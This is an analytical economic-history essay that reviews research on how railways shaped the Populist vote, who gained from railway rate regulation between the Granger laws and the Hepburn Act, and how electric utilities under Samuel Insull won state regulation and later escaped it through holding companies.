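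I think dependence and unfairness mattered more than hardship. The best evidence is that, in Eichengreen and colleagues' data, counties with severe drought in 1895–96 gave Bryan fewer votes than other counties. Drought is among the worst hardships a farmer can face, but nobody could blame it on a railway or the gold standard. However, the weather records start only in 1895, so they miss the most damaging droughts, and voters in the drought counties may have been punishing Bryan's party, the Democrats, who held the White House.

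### How to measure a railway's reach

Recent studies examine where farmers voted for the protest rather than whether they were right. This requires a measure of how much the railways had changed each county. One measure is miles of track, and the other is market access, which adds up all the markets a county can reach and gives less weight to those that are expensive to get to.

Han and Milner use a version that counts only seaports, because they are interested in foreign trade. For each port they take the value of its trade, T, and the cost in dollars of shipping a ton there from the county, t, and then add up the following over all ports:

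T × (1 + t/38.7)^−3.05

The 38.7 is the average price of a ton of goods, so the term in brackets measures how much transport adds to the price. The exponent sets how quickly trade falls as transport costs rise.

Suppose a county is 1,000 miles by rail from one port, and its farmers must first haul their wheat 40 miles by wagon to reach a station. These studies use historical estimates of 0.63 cents per ton-mile for rail and 23.1 cents for wagons. The 40 miles by wagon therefore cost $9.24 a ton, more than the $6.30 for 1,000 miles by rail. The county gets credit for about 36 per cent of the port's trade. When a branch line replaces the wagons, the total cost drops from $15.54 to $6.30 a ton and the credit rises to about 63 per cent. That is roughly a one-standard-deviation rise in Han and Milner's data, so it is a typical difference between counties.

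The rates are national averages, and they are the same for every railway in every year. This is a serious limit, because a company that charged a captive town double looks the same in the data as one that charged a fair price. Market access can therefore show whether the arrival of cheap transport moved votes, but not whether the abuses described in the last section did.

### Four studies of the protest vote

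Eichengreen and colleagues compared Bryan's share of the 1896 vote across counties, allowing for the Democratic vote in 1892, religion, race, immigration, industry and differences between states. Bryan did better where track was sparse, where mortgage interest was higher and where crop prices had fallen more since 1886. Cotton and tobacco counties supported him more than their price falls would predict.

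They then asked what would have changed the result. Crop prices had fallen by 22 per cent on average, and a further loss of about 20 per cent would have made Bryan president, but only about 40 of more than 2,000 counties had seen a fall that large. Mortgage rates would have had to average 10 per cent instead of 8 for Bryan to win. He still lost however much they reduced the railway track, because the states with the most track were ones McKinley had won easily.

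Klein and colleagues preferred to use the 1892 election, when the Populists had their own candidate. They used the cost of shipping goods from each county to New York and Chicago, and gave more weight to counties that grew more wheat. Doubling the cost to New York was associated with a Populist vote share 14 points higher, and doubling the cost to Chicago with a share about 8 points higher. The result held when they dropped Colorado, Montana and Nevada, where silver mining could have explained the vote. Denser railways were again associated with fewer Populist votes.

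These are large effects. Weaver also did well in some of the six territories that became states between the 1888 and 1892 elections, winning 52 per cent of the vote in Idaho, 49 per cent in North Dakota and 46 per cent in Wyoming. But those three figures overstate support for the Populists, because the Democrats ran no electors there and told their supporters to back Weaver. The statistical comparison is more reliable because it sets counties against others in the same state. Klein and colleagues describe their results as associations, which seems right, because frontier counties differed from settled ones in many ways besides the cost of transport.

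Han and Milner's study is the broadest. They gathered county returns for president, the House and governor from 1870 to 1900 and classified 279 parties. Of these, 65 met their narrow definition of populist, which required a party to set a pure people against a corrupt elite and claim that it alone spoke for the people. They then tracked each county over time. A one-standard-deviation rise in port access was associated with a 2.4-point increase in populist parties' share of the presidential vote, which averaged 8 per cent. With all their controls, the estimate falls to about 1.8 points and is only marginally significant. The estimates for House and governor elections are under one point.

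They think the cause was exposure to world prices. Their persuasive evidence is that the effect was stronger in counties that already relied in 1870 on cotton, barley and wheat, the crops whose prices fell most over the next thirty years. Their other test is weaker. They report that crop prices fell more in counties whose port access grew, but their price index uses national prices, weighted by what each county grew. It can show that well-connected counties grew crops whose national prices fell more, but not that the railway lowered the price at the local station. Standard trade theory predicts that the railway raised it.

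Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026), in *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, also treat the railway as a source of competition. A new line lets a county sell to more places, but it also brings in goods from more places. They measured the competitive pressure each county faced from all the others because railways had cut transport costs between 1870 and 1890. In counties one standard deviation more exposed, the People's Party won nearly 3 points more in the 1894 congressional elections. The effect was concentrated in counties that specialised in a few crops, where a fall in one price hit almost everyone.

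### Sparse railways or growing ones?

These results look contradictory. In some, the protest came from places the railways had barely reached, and in others from places they had just transformed.

| Study | Election | Vote | Railway measure | More protest votes where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichengreen and colleagues | President, 1896 | Bryan | Track per square mile (level) | track was sparse |
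| Klein and colleagues | President, 1892 | People's Party | Cost of shipping to New York and Chicago (level, and change since 1880) | costs were high, and slightly more where they had fallen most |
| Han and Milner | President, House and governor, 1870–1900 | All populist parties | Access to ports (change) | access had grown |
| Anelli and colleagues | House, 1894 | People's Party | Competition from other counties (change) | competition had grown |

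Bryan's vote is an impure measure of Populism, since he was also the regular Democratic candidate, and in the South the Populists had spent years fighting the Democrats. But the choice of election matters less than one might expect, because Klein and colleagues found both patterns in a single election and the same set of counties. Counties with higher costs in 1890 had more Populist votes, and so did counties where costs had fallen more over the previous decade, although the second effect was tiny, at 0.6 points for a doubling of the fall.

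The studies differ mostly in whether they compare levels of market access or changes in it. Suppose wheat sells for $1 a bushel in New York and costs 50 cents to grow in western Nebraska. If transport costs 60 cents, nobody there grows wheat to sell. A new railway cuts that to 35 cents, settlers arrive, and they clear 15 cents a bushel. The county's access has improved more than almost anywhere else in the country, but it is still among the worst, and the county is full of indebted new farmers who spend about a third of the New York price on transport. A researcher who compares counties in 1890 will find the protest where transport is expensive, and one who follows counties from 1870 will find it where transport became cheaper. Both findings can come from the same Nebraska counties. Han and Milner's map shows the largest gains in port access in Nebraska, Kansas and parts of the Dakotas.

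This also explains why farmers in the East, who lost sales to western grain, protested less. They lived near cities and could switch to milk, vegetables or poultry, or take a job in town, while settlers on the plains had no such alternatives.

I find this reconciliation convincing on the direction of the effects, but much less so on their size. Klein and colleagues found that their estimates grew much larger when they stopped comparing counties within the same state, because state politics mattered so much. Han and Milner control for fixed differences between counties and for national swings, but not for swings specific to one state, so a strong Populist organisation in Kansas may explain part of their effect.

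Researchers still disagree about what the farmers were voting against. In Klein and colleagues' account, it was the railway companies and grain merchants, who took too large a cut. For Han and Milner and for Anelli and colleagues, it was the world market, to which the railway would have exposed farmers whoever owned it. Uniform freight rates cannot settle this. The best evidence that the companies were partly to blame comes from local studies. Michael Magliari found that Populism failed in the Californian wheat districts where farmers could ship by water instead of paying the Southern Pacific Railroad. A study of Kansas also linked the Populist vote to railway monopoly, among several other factors.

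So the second link in the chain from technology to realignment, that gains and losses fall unevenly, needs amending. Many of the people who organised had gained from the railway, or would not have been farming there without it. Their common problem was that they couldn't stop using it.

### Richer counties, weaker farmers

Railways also changed who lived in the farm counties. *Trains, Trade, and Transformation* (Scheve and Serlin, 2022) examines why the Republicans, who supported high tariffs, grew stronger even in the counties that gained most from cheap transport. This was surprising because cheap transport had made American farmers major exporters, and exporters usually want free trade.

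The proposed explanation is migration. Better access to a port raises the price a farmer gets for wheat, which raises the value of land and the demand for labour. Landowners get richer, but the workers who move in come to outnumber them. Because these workers don't own land, they gain little from exports and are more likely to vote for the tariff.

The data cover 1880 to 1900, and the comparisons are between counties in the same state. A rise of about one standard deviation in access to the nearest major port was associated with roughly 9 per cent more people, higher land values and a farm share of employment nearly 3 percentage points lower. The Democrats, who favoured low tariffs, lost about 5 points of the two-party vote, or about 2 with the fullest controls. The whole effect came from the more agricultural counties. Local newspapers also became more protectionist, judging by the wording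 of their articles on trade.

Losing voters to the Populists would have lowered the Democrats' share of the two-party vote without converting anyone to tariffs, but it probably doesn't explain the shift. The shift was stronger in the 1880s, before the People's Party existed, and it remains when Scheve and Serlin leave out any single election. Port access also had no effect on their newspaper measure of populism. Han and Milner, however, find more populist votes and no stable pattern for the two main parties. I wouldn't treat either study as refuting the other, because they define access differently and one measures populism in newspapers while the other measures it in votes.

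If Scheve and Serlin are right, farmers lost influence partly because the railway made their counties prosper. The loss was slow, no lobbyist arranged it, and electing Bryan would not have stopped it.

### How the major parties absorbed the Populists

The People's Party barely survived Bryan's defeat, and by 1900 the combined vote for third parties had collapsed. But the major parties adopted many of the People's Party's demands. Historians use the term absorption when major parties take up a protest movement's demands and the movement fades.

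Many Populist demands later became law. Congress created postal savings banks in 1910. The Sixteenth Amendment allowed a federal income tax in 1913, eighteen years after the Supreme Court had struck one down, and the direct election of senators came the same year. The Warehouse Act of 1916 let farmers borrow against stored crops, which was much of the subtreasury plan, though without the government warehouses. Congress set up federal farm loan banks in 1916 and banks for shorter-term farm loans in 1923. The platform had also called for limits on immigration, which Congress restricted severely in the 1920s.

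The parties left out the farmers' boldest demands. The country never went back to coining silver at a ratio of sixteen to one with gold. The federal government ran the railways for a little over two years around the end of the First World War, then gave them back to their private owners. Farmers got regulation of the railways but not lasting public ownership.

The major parties could also absorb farmers' protest early. In Iowa, both parties took up farmers' complaints and passed reforms, and the People's Party never won much support, although farmers with similar problems in neighbouring states voted for it in large numbers. This is probably the clearest case of absorption, because the reforms preceded the party's weak results.

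Nationally, however, the Populist party collapsed a decade or more before most of the laws passed, so the laws can't have caused its collapse. Fusion with the Democrats had already left it without its own presidential candidate or its best issue. Crop prices began to rise in 1896, and new gold from South Africa and the Klondike then expanded the money supply, much as the Populists had hoped silver would. In the South, Democrats used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep black citizens, and sometimes poor whites, from voting. Many potential Populist voters were therefore shut out of elections rather than absorbed by another party.

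Anelli and colleagues put more weight on trust. They argue that voters who no longer expect to gain from the market come to prefer politicians who commit to a fixed policy over those who use their own judgement. "Sixteen to one" fits this argument, since anyone could check whether a president had delivered it. The mainstream parties could win such voters back because they had the money and the institutions to make believable promises of their own. Anelli and colleagues think that governments today lack both, which may be why modern populism has lasted longer.

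Anelli and colleagues have a point about money. The federal government of 1896 had no income tax, which left an enormous source of revenue untapped, and it had hardly begun to lend to farmers or regulate business. A government that already does all these things, and is deep in debt, has less that is new to offer. The institutional half of the argument is harder to judge, because the institutions of the 1890s were not obviously trustworthy. State legislatures chose senators, and railways courted them. The exposure measure is also tested against thousands of votes, while the claim about absorption rests on one movement, which Anelli and colleagues themselves describe as the only major one in American history that the main parties absorbed so quickly.

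## Who gained from railway rate regulation?

Rate regulation, public control of the prices a railway may charge, began in the states two decades before the People's Party existed.

### The states act first

Many early railway charters already capped rates, but costs fell in the 1860s, so caps set in the 1850s soon became too high to restrain the railways. Kanazawa and Noll (1994) argue in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* that farmers also turned to politics because of a change in the courts. Shippers had been able to sue over unfair rates in their own county courthouse. From 1863, Congress and the Supreme Court moved most of these cases to federal courts, which usually sat in the distant state capital and had less sympathetic juries.

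Illinois put railway regulation into its constitution in 1870. Voters decided on that article separately from the rest, so Kanazawa and Noll could compare support by county. Rural counties backed it overwhelmingly, though support was weaker in those that had no railway yet. Some voters there probably believed the companies' warning that regulation would stop construction. Regulation apparently didn't slow construction in Illinois.

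Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin all passed Granger laws in 1873 and 1874, but most were short-lived, and only Illinois kept a strong one. Minnesota gave a board the power to set maximum rates in 1874, but a year later replaced it with a single commissioner who could only inspect the companies' books and report to the governor. Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876. The Grange was shrinking at the same time. In Iowa, the number of local granges per 100,000 farm people fell from 806 in September 1874 to 382 within two years.

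The railways also went to court, arguing that a cap on rates took their property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Munn v. State of Illinois* (1877), a case about a grain warehouse in Chicago. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control, as ferrymen and millers had for centuries. The Court upheld the railway laws at the same time. Waite advised owners who feared abuse by legislatures to turn to the voters for protection, not the courts.

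Nine years later the Court took back much of what it had allowed. The Wabash railway had charged $39 to carry a carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and $65 for a carload of the same weight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer. Illinois law forbade charging more for the shorter trip. In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886), the majority held that only Congress could regulate a journey between states, including the part inside Illinois. The state could still control rates between its own towns, but much of its grain went to the East, and no federal law yet covered the rates for shipping it there.

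### A commission that could not set rates

President Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887. It required "reasonable and just" rates, which common carriers already owed their customers under the common law, and it made railways publish them. It banned rebates, drawbacks and pools. Its short-haul clause banned charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, under "substantially similar circumstances". A new five-member Interstate Commerce Commission would hear complaints, summon witnesses and order railways to stop breaking the law, but a railway could ignore an order until a court enforced it.

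The act combined two rival bills. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat who had been the Confederacy's postmaster general, wanted fixed rules that shippers could enforce in court, because he expected the railways to win over any commission. Senator Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, wanted a commission with wide discretion and would have let the railways pool their traffic. The act included Reagan's bans and Cullom's commission, and the commission could grant exceptions to the short-haul clause.

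For ten years the commissioners assumed they could replace a rate they found unreasonable with a lower one. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given them this power. Later that year it decided a complaint from Troy, Alabama, which paid more for freight than Montgomery, a bigger town farther along the line with a navigable river. The law barred railways from charging more for a shorter haul on the same line only when circumstances were similar, and the Court held that competition at the more distant town could make them dissimilar. Railways charged distant cities less mainly because those cities had other carriers, so this exception covered most of the cases the clause was written for.

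Congress repaired the law in stages, as the table shows.

| After | Unreasonable rates | Higher charges for short hauls | Secret rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1887 act | Commission orders the railway to stop; courts enforce | Illegal in similar circumstances, unless the commission grants an exception | Illegal |
| The 1897 rulings | Commission cannot name a replacement rate | Legal where the distant town has competing carriers | Illegal |
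| Elkins Act, 1903 | No change | No change | Any departure from the published rate is an offence, for the shipper as well as the railway |
| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Commission sets a maximum rate after a complaint | No change | Heavier penalties |
| Mann-Elkins Act, 1910 | Commission can also suspend increases | Illegal unless the commission grants an exception | No change |

The Hepburn Act made the biggest change. It let the commission's orders take effect without a court's help, so a railway that objected had to sue. (The act was named after William Hepburn, an Iowa congressman, not the New Yorker who chaired the earlier Hepburn committee on rebates.)

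### When a ban on dearer short hauls helps

The short-haul clause attracted the most attention in 1887, but it did not guarantee lower rates for farm towns. The railway in the earlier example, which charges a town $60 a carload and a city $20, can comply by giving up the city's freight and still charge the town $60.

That result depends on the city's other carriers continuing to charge $20. If those carriers are railways with captive towns of their own, the ban may force them to cut their town rates whenever they cut their city rates to win traffic. Rate wars become more expensive for them, so the city's rate may rise. Suppose it settles at $35 and both places send as much freight as before. The town saves $25 a carload and the railway's daily profit rises from $750 to $875, with the city paying for both gains.

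Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast prove a general version of this in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987). A binding ban on charging more for a short haul than a longer one lowers short-haul rates, and it raises long-haul rates unless the railways compete perfectly on long hauls. Railways can gain even if they collude no more than before. In the example, however, the town gets no benefit because the railway abandons the city, which their model doesn't allow. Competition from river steamboats is the most likely reason for a railway to do this, because a steamboat company has no captive inland towns and can keep charging $20.

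Rates moved roughly as the model predicts. Even economists who think the act served the railways accept that short-haul rates fell after 1887, while long-haul rates rose modestly. The long-haul increase may have had other causes, such as strong demand for freight. In 1897 the commission boasted that it had ended flagrant discrimination against local shippers everywhere except parts of the Southeast.

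### Farmers, merchants or the railways?

Historians disagree about who wanted railway rate regulation. Solon Buck, who wrote the classic histories of the Grange in the 1910s, credited farmers who sought protection from monopolies. The state laws fit this account well, but the federal act came more than ten years after the Grange's peak.

Lee Benson argued in 1955 that New York merchants mattered more. They were losing trade to other ports and blamed the railways' rates. Other businessmen also wanted a law. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, trace Reagan's bill to James Hopkins, a Pittsburgh congressman trying to help independent oil refiners against Standard Oil. Hopkins's 1876 bill already banned rebates and required railways to publish their rates.

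Gabriel Kolko's *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) argued, against the usual account, that the railways themselves wanted federal regulation, because their pools kept collapsing and state laws were a nuisance. A federal commission could steady rates and keep the states out. Economists at the time were developing a similar idea, regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. Kolko's claim was stronger, since he held that the industry had backed the law from the start.

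In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast argued that the act was instead a deal between railways and short-haul shippers at the expense of long-haul shippers, who had benefited from the rate wars. In their account, short-haul shippers were strong in the House and railways in the Senate, so neither group could pass a law that made the other worse off.

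The text of the act is a serious problem for Kolko's account. The act banned pools, which the railways most wanted to legalise. Cullom had tried to allow them but failed.

### What investors expected

Economists can test these accounts with share prices, because a company's share price should rise when investors learn that a new law will increase its future profits. Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railways and for coal-mining companies, which shipped mostly over short hauls. They estimated how each group's returns normally moved with the stock market, bank clearings, iron production and the general price level. They then looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, when the Wabash decision made a federal law more likely, and in April and May 1887, when the new commission began hearings on the short-haul clause.

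Over those four months, coal shares gained about 16 per cent more than expected. Railways between Chicago and the Atlantic gained 11 per cent, and southern railways about 10. The other three railway groups gained 2 to 5 per cent, which could be chance. Gilligan and colleagues concluded that both railways and short-haul shippers expected to benefit.

They also tested Kolko's account. If the law's purpose was to prop up cartels, the railways whose cartels kept breaking down should have gained most, but they didn't. The gains were larger for railways that earned more on their capital, which suggests captive customers. But this test compares only five groups of railways, and it measures earnings by revenue, not profit.

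A bigger problem is that the Wabash decision ended state control of interstate rates, so railway shares might have risen even if nobody expected a federal law. Kolko also pointed out that both houses of Congress had passed railway bills by July 1886, three months before the decision, and disagreed only about the details. Poole and Rosenthal agree with him that a law was already coming. If so, investors learned much less about federal regulation from the decision than the study assumes. Nearly all of the southern railways' gain came in those two months.

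The gain on the Chicago lines is harder to dismiss, because most of it came in the spring of 1887. However, the version of the study that Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast published in 1990 reports that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul clause reversed some of the railways' gains, which weakens the case that the clause caused them. The coal result is better evidence that shippers gained from the bargain, although it covers mining companies, not farmers. Farmers had no shares to trade, so the method cannot measure what they expected.

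### How congressmen voted

Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, used House votes instead. Their method places each congressman as a point on a map, close to members who usually vote the same way. Each vote is a straight line across the map, separating predicted yeas from predicted nays. A computer adjusts the points and lines to fit the recorded votes as closely as possible.

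A typical congressman cast about 900 votes in his career, on silver, pensions, tariffs and much else, so his position on the map reflects his general politics. Poole and Rosenthal then asked whether that position predicted his votes on the railway bills better than his district's economy did. They measured the economy with the Gilligan team's variables, including railway capital, returns on that capital and the value of farmland.

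General politics predicted members' railway votes much better than the economic measures did. On the three closest votes of 1886 and 1887, map positions alone correctly predicted 91 to 94 per cent of members' votes, compared with 73 to 81 per cent for the economic measures. Guessing that everyone voted with the majority would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. This result could be circular, because railway votes helped to place members on the map. But Poole and Rosenthal got almost the same results when they placed members using only 161 earlier votes, four of which concerned the railway bill.

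The main support for regulation came from the South, a fact most earlier histories overlooked. When the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104, members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan by 57 to 4, while only about one in twenty New England members did. The debates were almost entirely about the lines between Chicago and New York, perhaps because nobody needed to persuade the South. Northern investors controlled many southern railways, so lower rates would have moved money from North to South.

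Southern whites wanted federal protection from railway companies but did not want it extended to Black passengers, and this nearly broke up the coalition for regulation. In December 1884 James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, moved to ban racial discrimination in passenger trains. His amendment passed with the support of Republicans and many northern Democrats. Some of those Republicans backed it because southern members would probably vote against a bill that contained it. Reagan got the House to adjourn, and the next day the House voted by 132 to 124 to allow "separate but equal" facilities, which saved the bill there. The Senate removed that language, and the two chambers failed to agree on a bill that year.

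"General politics" can itself reflect economic interest. Abram Hewitt, a New York Democrat, complained in 1884 that the same House majority had resisted the gold standard, forced through a silver bill and was now attacking commerce. A poor, indebted region had an economic reason for each of these positions. So the votes count only against a narrow version of the interest theory, in which a congressman's vote depended on how far his constituents shipped their goods. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because most of the economic data were state averages, which are a poor guide to any one district.

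The votes weaken the claim that railways wanted the act. Members from states with more railway capital and higher returns were less likely to vote for the final compromise, although both Kolko's account and the bargain theory suggest the railways would have supported it.

### Did the railways capture the commission?

Some railway men hoped to gain from regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, who later became attorney general, advised the president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did little to supervise the railways, and that it would become more favorable to them over time.

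The Elkins Act is the best evidence for Kolko's argument. It freed the railways from rebates that no railway could safely stop paying on its own, and the Pennsylvania Railroad's lawyers helped to draft it. Smaller shippers also gained from it.

Regulatory capture doesn't explain the Interstate Commerce Commission's weakness before 1906. The commissioners interpreted the short-haul clause strictly from their first months and tried to lower rates, but federal judges stopped them. After the Hepburn Act strengthened the commission in 1906, it refused the general rate increases that the railways requested in 1910. The railways did gain from the delay in effective rate regulation, and from laws that dealt with rebates before rates.

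### The stronger agency that came first

Congress could have created a stronger commission in the 1880s. In *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*, Olmstead and Rhode (2019) point out that the Bureau of Animal Industry, founded in May 1884 to fight livestock disease, was older and far more powerful. It began with a budget of $150,000 and about two dozen staff. By 1887 its agents were quarantining districts, entering property without warrants, stopping rail traffic and destroying thousands of cattle. In 1889 it required railways to carry southern cattle in separate cars to stop the spread of Texas fever.

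Reagan fought the Bureau of Animal Industry as an unconstitutional threat to liberty, while Cullom supported it. There was a good case for acting quickly against contagious disease, since a sick herd could infect others before a court could rule. Livestock businesses also stood to gain, because European governments were restricting American meat and animals, and federal inspection might reopen those markets. Olmstead and Rhode found little evidence that the industry captured the bureau before the Second World War. They think the bureau often won over the industry instead, as business leaders came to see that its rules improved trade and productivity.

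The bureau's early record suggests that the federal government could regulate railways forcefully when it had the legal authority. The commission lacked that authority over rates, where the industry also had more to lose.

### Thirty-two years

In March 1874, near the Grange's peak, the House voted 121 to 115 for a bill by George McCrary, an Iowa Republican, to create a board of commissioners with the power to set maximum railway rates. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority of 54 to 19, never took it up. The Interstate Commerce Commission got the power to set maximum rates in 1906.

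Congress took thirteen of those thirty-two years to agree on a law. The commissioners then acted for ten years as if they could set rates, until the Supreme Court ruled that they could not. Congress took another nine years to give them that power explicitly. The states had been much faster, and Minnesota had a board that could set rates within a few years of the first protests, but the board lasted only one year.

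Farmers benefited from the power over railway rates that the Hepburn Act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1906, but their own movement was no longer strong enough to decide how the commission used it. A farmer who had joined the Grange at thirty in 1874 was by then sixty-two. The People's Party had collapsed, and crop prices had been rising for a decade. Theodore Roosevelt, a Republican president from New York, had led the campaign for the act, with support from merchants and manufacturers who wanted lower freight bills.

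## How did electric utilities win political protection, and why did they lose it?

The railways fought rate regulation for decades in Congress and the courts. Samuel Insull, the best-known man in the electricity business, asked for it in 1898, nine years before the states began to adopt it widely. In return, he wanted government to keep his competitors out.

### Franchises and city-owned plants

To run wires along a city's streets, an electric company needed a franchise, a contract with the city for a fixed number of years. Early systems used direct current, which lost voltage so quickly with distance that a generating station could serve only nearby customers. Several companies could therefore operate in one city, and the Cato Institute says cities relied on competing franchises from 1879 to 1907.

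The system of city contracts was corrupt. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) reports many stories of officials who threatened to let in a competitor unless a company paid them. Many states also let a city set whatever rates it liked once a company's contract ran out. A power station is no use anywhere else, so its owner would keep running it at any price that covered fuel and wages, even if that price never repaid the cost of building it. The utility was captive to the city, much as a farm town with only one railway was captive to that railway.

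Companies also faced a campaign to replace them with city-owned plants. McGuire and Granovetter trace this campaign to anger over high rates, poor service and careless safety in *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (1999). New York, Chicago, Detroit and hundreds of smaller places considered public ownership from 1895, and more than 230 set up their own systems. By 1907 public bodies owned 27 per cent of the plants that served the public, but these made only 8 per cent of the sales. Private companies bribed city officials and cut prices to drive the new plants out. They also persuaded General Electric not to sell equipment to cities and got bankers, including J. P. Morgan, to refuse them capital.

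According to McGuire and Granovetter, nearly all studies of the period before 1905 found that public plants charged less than private ones for service at least as good. But most public plants were small, judging by their sales, so this doesn't prove that a city could have run a large system as cheaply.

### What Insull asked for

In 1898 Insull, formerly Thomas Edison's secretary, ran Chicago Edison and was president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints much of his speech to the association's members in Chicago that June. Insull argued that competition frightens investors, who then charge more for their money. He said that competitors always end up merging, and that customers keep paying for the duplicate plants and the expensive loans. He proposed that each territory should have one company, with public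 bodies fixing its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit".

He also argued against city ownership, saying that government can control a private company from outside, but when it runs the company itself, the only way to reform the management is to vote out the party in power.

The speech did not settle whether cities or states should regulate utilities. Insull came to prefer state commissions because they would take regulation out of city politics, where the campaign for public ownership was strong. Most other utility executives opposed the idea at first.

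Changes in technology strengthened Insull's case. Alternating current could travel long distances, so one large station could replace many small ones. Lyon and Wilson use census figures from 1917 to show that unit costs were still falling with size at plants that produced 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 700,000 typical customers and far more than most cities needed. A large company could also sell to factories and streetcars during the day and to homes in the evening, using the same generators for both. In Chicago, Insull lowered his price from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909. Illinois had no state commission for electricity until 1914, so state regulation can't explain the drop.

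From 1905 to 1907, the National Civic Federation, a group of business leaders, trade unionists and public figures, compared public and private ownership of utilities. Its report strongly influenced the state laws that followed. McGuire and Granovetter read the private papers of those involved and concluded that utility executives and the federation's leaders had steered the study towards privately owned monopolies under state regulation.

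Massachusetts had had a weak commission since the 1880s, and Wisconsin and New York created powerful ones in 1907. Under the Wisconsin law, which other states copied, a new company needed a certificate that the public required its services, which in practice protected the existing company from competition. The commission also set rates and oversaw new plant and new shares. A city could still take over its electric company, but only by buying the company's assets. Twenty-two states adopted state regulation between 1911 and 1915. Reformers who distrusted city councils also supported it, which helps explain why it spread much faster than railway regulation had.

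### The rate formula

State commissions still use a version of the formula that Insull described, including when they decide what data centres should pay:

required revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × value of the plant)

Suppose a utility has operating costs of $60 million a year and plant worth $200 million, and the commission allows it a return of 8 per cent. The return is $16 million, so the company needs $76 million a year. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a secure monopoly persuades investors to accept 6 per cent, the company needs only $72 million and the price falls to 7.2 cents, which illustrates Insull's point about investors.

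Under the formula, a utility recovers from customers what it spends on fuel and wages, but it also earns a yearly return on what it spends on plant. Suppose investors would accept a 6 per cent return but the commission allows 8, and the utility is considering a $50 million plant that would save $2.5 million a year in fuel. Financing the plant would cost $3 million a year, more than it saves, so it isn't worth building. But the company may charge customers $4 million a year for it, so its owners gain $1 million a year while customers, even after the fuel savings, pay $1.5 million more.

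Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962. It is hard to measure, and McKay (1978) criticised all four early attempts to test it on American electric utilities. The effect disappears if the commission allows a lower return than investors demand, because the company would then rather not build at all.

A company can also raise its revenue without building anything, by persuading the commission that its plant is worth more. If the commission values the same $200 million of plant at $250 million, the required revenue rises to $80 million. The economist Gregg Jarrell found that utilities under state regulation had unusually high book values.

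### Customers or companies?

George Stigler and Claire Friedland were the first to test whether state regulation lowered electricity prices. Their 1962 study compared states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no state regulation, and allowed for differences in income, urban population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. The result helped persuade a generation of economists that regulators achieved little.

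Stigler and Friedland's finding that regulation had little effect on electricity prices was partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the effect look a tenth of its true size. They had also used the wrong kind of logarithm for how they interpreted the result. The corrected estimate was that prices were about a quarter lower in regulated states, but it was still statistically weak.

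Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) offers another explanation for that gap. He found that the first states to regulate were those where companies competed and prices were already low. If so, a comparison of states in the 1920s would wrongly attribute the low prices to regulation. After regulation, prices in those states fell more slowly than in other states, and profits rose. Jarrell concluded that regulation mainly benefited the companies, since they had the most to gain from a monopoly where competition was strongest.

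His evidence also has a weakness. Prices during a rate war are often too low to last, as the railways had found, and Insull would have expected them to rise when competitors merged, with or without a commission.

*The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) argues that utility executives accepted regulation because they were struggling to raise money. Using data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919, it finds that state regulation reduced borrowing costs, but only slightly. So Insull was right that regulation would lower borrowing costs, but customers gained little from it. *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation* (Knittel, 2006) finds that states regulated earlier if they were short of generating capacity or if few homes had electricity, which suggests that householders wanted regulation too. States with strong industrial and coal-mining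 interests also regulated earlier.

Lyon and Wilson tried to distinguish between the two explanations. If regulation protected honest companies from corrupt cities, the companies should have invested more after it arrived. If the companies had captured the commissions, they should have charged more, sold less and needed fewer power stations, although the Averch–Johnson effect may still lead them to use too much plant for each unit they sell. Lyon and Wilson followed private generating capacity by state from 1902 to 1937 and found that it grew more slowly under state regulation, by about 51 percentage points over five years, compared with average growth of 117 per cent in states without it. They calculate that capacity in the average regulated state would have been 75 per cent higher by 1937 if the state had left regulation to the cities.

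Figures that large are hard to believe, especially the 195 per cent for California. Most states had commissions by the 1920s, so the later comparisons rest on the few that did not, which may have been unusual in other ways. The direction of the finding is more credible than its size because it agrees with Jarrell's results on prices.

The commissions gave electric companies a secure monopoly at once, while customers had to rely on the commissions' skill at checking costs for as long as the monopoly lasted. This criticism is better supported than Bradley's (1996). *The Origins of Political Electricity* argues that regulation answered no market failure, only the ambitions of businessmen and politicians. That is too strong, because large power stations did produce electricity at a lower cost per unit, and city politics did put investors at risk.

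### How holding companies escaped the commissions

A state commission could check a local utility's costs only if it could trace them. In the 1920s holding companies, which usually operated in many states, took control of most utilities. By 1930 nineteen holding companies controlled 90 per cent of the country's operating utilities (Kent 1993, *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*). Insull's Middle West Utilities served 4,741 communities in thirty states and Canada.

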